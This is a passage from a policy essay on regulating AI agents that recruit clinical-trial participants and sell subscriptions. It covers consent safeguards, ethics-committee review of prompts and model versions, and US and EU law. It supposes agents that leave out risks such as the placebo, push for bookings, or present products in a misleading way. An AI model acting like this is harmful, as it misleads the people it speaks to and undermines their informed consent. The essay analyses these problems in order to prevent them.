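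The operator should also stop the agent from contacting the person during the waiting period. If it calls three times to ask how she is getting on, it puts pressure on her during a day meant for reflection. One neutral message at the end is enough, and it should make yes and no equally easy to choose.

A delay means that some people who wanted to join will forget, and enrolment will take longer. A day's wait is impossible in a trial of emergency stroke treatment, and awkward for patients who are about to leave hospital. The final conversation should be possible by phone, so that people who took a day off work or travelled a long way don't have to do it twice. Firms also find the rule hard to implement, and the FCA's *Firms’ preparations to comply with the cryptoasset financial promotions regime* lists the waiting period and the knowledge test among the requirements that gave them the most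 trouble.

A fixed period for every study would be crude. Ana's six-month trial easily justifies a day or more, but a ten-minute questionnaire doesn't.

### Someone else to take the consent

The person who takes consent should not benefit when someone agrees to take part. A coordinator who earns a bonus for each participant loses money by telling Ana that the trial sounds like a poor fit for her, while one with a fixed salary does not. The proposal to separate product advice from commercial goals is based on the same reasoning.

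*Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent* (Kusterbeck, 2025) lists questions that Adrian Zai, a research informatics specialist at UMass Chan Medical School, thinks ethics committees should ask about AI-written consent forms. One is whether participants can reach human researchers with their concerns. That is a useful minimum, but Ana would have to make contact herself, and she won't raise a concern about a placebo she has never heard of. A separate consent-taker would speak to every participant, whether or not they had raised a concern.

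The separation can easily become a formality. The coordinator might receive a note from the agent that Ana is keen and has passed her quiz, and then spend three minutes collecting her signature. Or the coordinator might have a fixed salary but work for a site that the sponsor pays per participant, under a manager who looks at the monthly totals. The consent-taker could instead begin by asking Ana what she thinks the study is for, and read the agent's notes only afterwards. The operator should also record how often people decline during these conversations. If nobody ever does, the consent-taker is probably not giving people a real chance to refuse.

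Having a separate person take consent is likely to be the most expensive safeguard, because it brings back the staff time the agent was meant to save. Small sites may not have anyone suitable. It could also exclude people who find it easier to speak to a machine, and people who can only talk at night unless the consent-taker works some evenings. A sensible compromise would be to require a separate person for trials with serious risks and let low-risk studies use a separately run test instead.

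### Leaving, and agreeing again

Ana's consent has to last for the full six months of the trial, during which she may forget what she heard, lose the enthusiasm the agent gave her or feel ill. She has the right to leave at any time, but in practice that right depends on how hard it is to leave.

An exit is easy if one message or call is enough, nobody demands a reason, and the agent handling it has no retention target. The FCA's examples of poor practice include extra steps for customers who want to leave, and a trial should meet at least that standard. Staff may still need to tell Ana how to stop the pill safely and ask her to come to a final check-up, which she must be free to refuse.

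Participants who leave make a trial smaller and can bias its results, so operators have a reason to make leaving difficult while appearing to allow it. For instance, an operator might promise Ana that she can leave whenever she likes, then route her call to an agent that asks four times whether she is sure. If participants can leave only through an app, those who have lost their password or never used the app won't be able to leave.

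Renewed consent means asking people again when something important changes, such as when researchers discover a new side effect, and at set points in a long study. Knapen and colleagues suggest that AI tools could keep explaining a study after people have joined, which fits the idea of consent as a continuing process. They also hope this will reduce dropout. The two aims can conflict, since an honest reminder of the risks will sometimes lead a participant to leave.

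UK crypto sellers must reclassify a customer after 12 months if they want to go on making offers, so their permission lapses if the customer doesn't respond. That default wouldn't work in a drug trial, where stopping treatment because someone missed a text message could be dangerous. The opposite default, counting silence as agreement, makes it easy to renew consent on paper without asking anybody. If Ana doesn't reply, a member of staff should ring her, tell her what has changed and ask whether she still wants to take part.

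## Which rules apply and who can enforce them

An operator can ignore all of these safeguards unless a law, a regulator or an ethics committee requires them. Research rules require far more of a recruiting agent than sales rules do. But consumer regulators can impose heavier fines and have more experience acting against companies that mislead people.

### The duty to minimise undue influence

Two sets of US rules protect research participants. The Common Rule governs studies that federal agencies support, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has parallel rules for studies of the products it regulates, no matter who funds the studies. A drug company is funding Ana's trial, so the FDA's rules apply.

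The FDA's regulation, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (eCFR), lets an investigator seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". The Common Rule has the same wording, reproduced in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*.

This standard is demanding because nobody has to prove that the agent changed Ana's mind, only that the investigator allowed circumstances that made undue influence more likely than necessary. A system prompt that instructs the agent to get a booking before the call ends would be hard to defend. But the duty falls on the investigator, who may never have seen the prompt that a recruitment firm wrote.

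The same FDA rule forbids any spoken or written wording that appears to release the sponsor from liability for negligence. An agent that told Ana she couldn't hold the company responsible for an AI's mistakes would probably break the rule.

The FDA's older *Informed Consent Information Sheet* treats recruitment, including advertising, as the beginning of the consent process, and BRANY's *FDA Releases Guidance on Informed Consent* reports the same position in the guidance that replaced it. The FDA's advice on recruitment also asks ethics committees to consider the scripts that receptionists use to screen callers, and a recruiting agent does the same job. Guidance isn't binding, but a committee can rely on it if an operator argues that a call that only books a visit is outside the consent rules and the committee's authority.

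Some studies fall outside the rules or face lighter ones:

- *Private studies of unregulated products.* If a company pays for its own survey about headaches, neither set of rules applies, although some universities and states impose similar duties.
- *Work that isn't research.* A hospital that tests an agent only to improve its own booking system generally doesn't need committee review.
- *Exempt research.* The Common Rule exempts some low-risk work, such as brief and harmless behavioural experiments.
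- *Studies with a waiver.* A committee can waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise and won't harm participants' rights or welfare.

Ana's drug trial couldn't get a waiver of informed consent, but an experiment that randomly assigns callers to two versions of a recruiting prompt might get one, as the Duke experiment on invitations did. That waiver would cover only the comparison of prompts, so the investigator would still need Ana's consent to the trial.

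Since 2019, the Common Rule has required consent to begin with a short summary of the key information. The FDA proposed a matching requirement in September 2022, but the Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the FDA hadn't finalised it. Ana's sponsor therefore has no binding duty to put the most important facts first.

### Why a committee can't just approve a script

An ethics committee reviews the protocol, the consent form and the recruitment materials before anyone joins a trial. But Peter Vasilenko, who chairs a US committee, warns that generic, marketing-led campaigns often bypass this review (*It's A Mad Men World For IRB Review Of Clinical Trial Advertisements*, 2026). For example, a firm could advertise "migraine studies" in general, have an agent question everyone who responds, and only then match them to an approved trial.

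Even when the committee does see the agent, it learns little from a script, because a generative agent composes its answers as it goes. The committee might read ten excellent sample answers, and Ana might then ask a question that none of them covers. The agent may word its reply to the same question differently the next day, and the company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer version. In the German study of consent texts, the model left out the risk of bleeding when asked only for subtle nudging.

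Bard concludes from problems like these that prior review of persuasive AI is impossible. It is impossible to approve every sentence in advance, but a committee could approve the system that produces the sentences and set limits on how it behaves:

| The operator submits | The committee checks | The operator must return if |
|---|---|---|
| Every system prompt | Whether it sets a booking target or tells the agent how to overcome hesitation | It changes any wording that could affect what callers hear |
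| The model's version and settings | Whether the operator tested this exact version | The supplier or operator changes the model |
| The documents the agent can consult | Whether they include the safety reports | It removes a document or researchers find a new risk |
| Results of test calls | How often the agent leaves out important facts | Later tests exceed an agreed limit |
| A plan for logging and sampling real calls | Whether someone independent will read them | Complaints or omissions rise |

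Statistics can help to set the limits. If an agent mentions the placebo in all of 300 varied test calls, the committee can be about 95% confident that the true omission rate is below 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of calls. But if the agent then spoke to 70,000 people, about as many as Grove's had dealt with by early 2025, a 1% omission rate would mean 700 of them were never told about the placebo.

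The committee therefore also needs evidence from real calls. If the omission rate rose to 3%, a random sample of 100 calls would have a 95% chance of containing at least one omission (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Reading 100 transcripts a month is a modest task for an operator that saves a lot of staff time by using the agent.

US rules already require researchers to report changes to approved research, and to get the committee's permission first unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. So if the agent starts giving dangerous advice, the operator can fix it at once and report the change afterwards. But these rules cover only changes to what the committee approved. If the approval letter just says "AI chatbot for pre-screening", the operator could claim that a more aggressive prompt isn't a change. Naming the prompt and model version in the letter would make that claim much harder to defend.

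Some universities now ask for this kind of information. The University of Michigan added questions about AI to its ethics applications in May 2026, as described in its *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. Researchers must declare any AI that interacts with participants, state whether it adapts over time and explain how they will monitor it. They also need approval before changing how a study uses AI, though the guidance doesn't specify whether rewording a prompt counts as a change.

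Committee review could cause delays, and an operator shouldn't have to wait weeks for a meeting just to correct a clinic's opening hours. US rules let a single experienced reviewer approve minor changes, and a committee could agree in advance which edits are trivial. The committee should be more hesitant to approve a change that the operator calls trivial but that raises bookings by a fifth.

### Recommendations on AI recruitment

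Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues (2026) find in *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* that regulators have issued little guidance on AI in trial recruitment and that there is no settled view of good practice. They examine AI across five areas of recruitment and make recommendations for everyone involved, including committees, sponsors and commercial recruiters. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Journal Articles*, the main concerns are privacy, bias, fair selection and openness about how AI finds and engages people.

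In a reply that Harvard Catalyst also summarises, Silverman, Ferraro and Blood argue that AI recruitment should stay under committee review and that a single assessment at the start isn't enough. They want monitoring to change as the technology and the evidence do. They also warn against "AI exceptionalism", which means holding AI to stricter standards than comparable human work. Their example is RECTIFIER, the tool that checks medical records against a trial's entry criteria. Reviewers can compare its decisions with a correct answer, which is much harder with a conversation. The warning is reasonable, but an agent that repeats the same fault on every call justifies some checks that a single nurse doesn't.

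The most detailed tool for committees is the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), developed with the review company WCG. It contains seven questions for reviewers. The third, whether the AI is the intervention under study or a tool for administering the research, largely determines the outcome for a recruiting agent.

If AI is the intervention, the reviewer asks whether the model is fixed or keeps learning, what would trigger a new review, and how the researchers will return to an acceptable version if performance gets worse. These are good questions to ask about a recruiting agent too, but the framework classes recruitment as administration, along with AI answers to participants' questions. Its short checklist for administrative uses covers the agent's role, testing, bias, data security, accountability and human oversight. The checklist has no question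 about whether the agent has a booking target or tries to persuade people. The MRCT Center also acknowledges that administrative uses "could fall out of the IRB's purview".

That concession is hard to reconcile with the FDA's view that consent begins with recruitment. A transcription tool may well be administrative, but an agent that explains the risks to Ana is carrying out part of the consent process. In 2026, the MRCT Center and WCG extended their project to AI in research administration, including recruitment and outreach, so a better checklist may follow.

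Federal bodies have mostly focused on other problems. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, approved its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. It deals mainly with large datasets and whether researchers can identify the people in them. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials, with an emphasis on efficiency, safety monitoring and choosing doses. Crowell & Moring's *FDA’s AI in Early Phase Clinical Trials RFI* suggests the pilot could shape standards for AI in recruitment. The FDA had received nearly 200 comments by the end of June, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). However, a request for comments creates no duties.

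The US government also wants trials to start faster. The health department's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), published in June, is a plan to keep early trials in the United States. It states that ethics approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient joins, and it promises "significant IRB reform". Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) reports that one option is to require a single ethics committee for each multi-site trial. This could improve oversight of recruiting agents, because one well-equipped committee could examine an agent's prompt better than twenty poorly equipped ones. But one lax committee could then approve a manipulative agent for every site.

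The plan also aims to reduce the financial burden of taking part. Mintz notes that it's unclear whether more generous support could raise concerns about undue influence on poorer people. For now, most of the plan consists of proposals, voluntary pilots and draft guidance (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

European trial law is stricter about who must explain a study. The 2014 EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires a qualified member of the research team to interview each person before they consent and check that they have understood. An AI agent can make the first call, but it can't replace that interview. The regulation also forbids undue influence, including financial influence. In May 2026, the EU published a third version of its guidelines for researchers who use generative AI. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* describes these guidelines as influential but non-binding.

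### Who can stop a trial recruiter

The ethics committee can act fastest. It can suspend or withdraw approval if researchers break its conditions, even if no one has been harmed. The FDA can inspect the records, send a warning letter, halt a drug trial or bar an investigator from future ones. The health department's human-research office can restrict an institution's right to run federally supported studies. No US regulator appears to have used these powers against a conversational agent for undue influence.

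None of these measures compensates Ana. The research rules don't give her a right to sue when they are broken, so she would need a claim under state law, for negligence or lack of informed consent, and would usually have to show that she was harmed.

Ana has a more direct remedy if the agent had no right to call her. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent before most calls that use an artificial voice, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. But this law covers whether the agent may call, so if Ana had agreed to the call, it wouldn't help her with anything the agent said.

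### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose fines under it since August of that year. To prove a breach, an authority must show four things:

1. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
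3. People made a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. It might cover an agent that learned Ana was behind with the rent and used this to pressure her.

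The bookseller's chatbot shows how hard it is to establish a breach of the main ban. A randomised comparison is good evidence for the third element, since the persuasion led about a third of the readers to end up with a different book. The instructions to promote certain books secretly would support the first element. But the fourth element would almost certainly not be met, because nobody suffers significant harm from a free book. The case would be much stronger if a chatbot persuaded people to join a drug trial with serious side effects or take out a ruinous loan.

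An authority doesn't have to prove that the operator meant to distort anyone's decision, because the effect is enough. It's less clear whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if the software learned it from booking data, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a system can still break the ban. The Act also allows ordinary advertising that complies with other laws, so persuasion alone isn't a breach.

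Article 50 is much easier to apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. An authority needs to prove only that the system failed to make this clear. But an operator can comply and still persuade people just as effectively, since the AI label made no difference to persuasion in the experiment that compared it with intent disclosure. Article 50 also requires an operator whose agent infers callers' emotions from their voices to tell them so, and this duty may be more useful on the phone.

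National authorities enforce both articles, and anyone can complain to them. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose AI. For large companies, the higher figure applies. No authority seems to have published a fine over a conversational agent under either article.

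The Act excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A sponsor might try to rely on this exclusion, but an agent sold to many trial sites looks more like a business tool than a research instrument.

### Consumer law

Older consumer laws also apply to AI agents, and they are often easier to use. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. An authority has to show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, but it doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the seller's turnover in the countries concerned.

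Italy's consumer authority has already applied rules of this kind to a conversational agent. In 2025 it investigated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that it could make up information, and it closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The case concerned a defect in the product, not a chatbot steering people towards a purchase.

EU customers can also undo many purchases themselves. Someone who buys at a distance usually has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, and up to 12 months longer if the seller didn't tell them about this right. Since 19 June 2026, sellers that take orders online have had to provide an easy way to withdraw online. Before a customer places an order, the website must show the price and make clear that ordering means having to pay. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind the customer.

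The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a customer who signs up for a free trial normally gets only one withdrawal period, which starts with the trial. If the seller didn't clearly explain that the subscription would later cost money, the customer gets a second period when the charges begin.

The United States has no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. Its main consumer law is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important. It is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its wider benefits don't outweigh. Only the FTC can enforce the Act, and a first offence often leads to an order to stop rather than a fine. A company that later breaks the order can owe more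 than $50,000 per violation.

For online subscriptions, the FTC has a stronger tool in the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which state attorneys general can also enforce. It requires sellers to state all the important terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent to the charge and provide a simple way to stop it. An appeals court struck down the FTC's broader "click-to-cancel" rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, but the 2010 Act still applies. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

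The FTC's cases about conversational agents have mostly concerned what companies said about their products. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" that the company hadn't adequately tested, and in 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational sales agents, over promises about earnings and refunds. Neither case depended on what an agent said to persuade a customer.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Who can act | Main sanction |
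|---|---|---|---|
| US research rules | The investigator didn't minimise undue influence, or changed approved research without permission | Ethics committee, FDA, human-research office | Suspended approval or a halted trial |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, a distorted decision and significant harm | National authorities, consumer groups | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The system didn't make clear that it was an AI | National authorities, consumer groups | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
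| EU unfair practices law | The practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision | Consumer authorities and groups, customers | Fines, compensation or an end to the contract |
| EU distance-selling law | The seller broke the rules on information, ordering or withdrawal | Consumer authorities and groups, customers | Refund, or no binding contract |
| FTC Act | Deception or unfairness | FTC | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
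| US online subscription law | Unclear terms, no informed consent or no simple way to cancel | FTC, state attorneys general | Penalties and refunds |

An operator can't escape these rules by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800 and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to disagree with it.

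### The sponsor's agent

Suppose an ethics committee has approved the prompt for the agent that calls Ana in Ohio. In March, the recruitment firm adds "do not end the call without a booking" to the prompt. The agent then fails to mention the placebo in 12% of calls, up from 1%, and bookings rise.

The committee could suspend recruitment as soon as it found out about the unreported change. If its approval named the prompt, the change would itself be a breach, and the committee would not have to argue about what counts as manipulation. If the approval covered only "a screening chatbot", the committee would have to rely on the general duty to minimise undue influence. That should be enough, but the firm would have more grounds to dispute the suspension.

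The FDA could also intervene, but it would probably learn of the problem only from an inspection or a complaint. The FTC's authority is doubtful because the sponsor isn't selling Ana anything. Ana may not complain, since she doesn't know what the agent left out. By law, her consent form must tell her whom to contact about her rights, but she won't see it until her first visit.

The investigator at the clinic is therefore best placed to protect her, and can ask her how she thinks her pill will be chosen and refuse to enrol her until she understands. The investigator could also report the pattern after meeting a few patients who had never heard of the placebo. If the trial were in Germany, the law would require that interview, and the AI Act would become relevant if participants suffered serious side effects.

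### The app seller's agent

Now suppose the agent selling the migraine app tells Ana that the first month is free and takes her card number, but doesn't mention the $30 a month, the $90 wristband or the annual commitment. In the United States, the FTC or her state's attorney general would have a strong case under the subscription law. They would need the transcript and the order page, but not the system prompt or an argument that the agent manipulated her. Ana could dispute the charges with her bank in the meantime.

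If she lived in Ireland, she could probably get out of the contract without a regulator's help. She might still be within a withdrawal period, and the contract might not bind her if the order page hid the duty to pay. An authority could also treat the missing price as a misleading omission. The authority would have little reason to use the AI Act's ban, because it would then have to prove significant harm. One customer's loss of a few hundred euros might not qualify, although the Act also counts harm to a group.

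A more careful seller would be much harder to stop. Its agent states every price, explains how to cancel and discloses that the app's maker pays for each sign-up. It then describes that app in four warm sentences and each rival in half a line. Every sentence is true. An authority could still argue that the overall presentation misleads people, but it would probably need a randomised comparison with a neutral agent to prove it.
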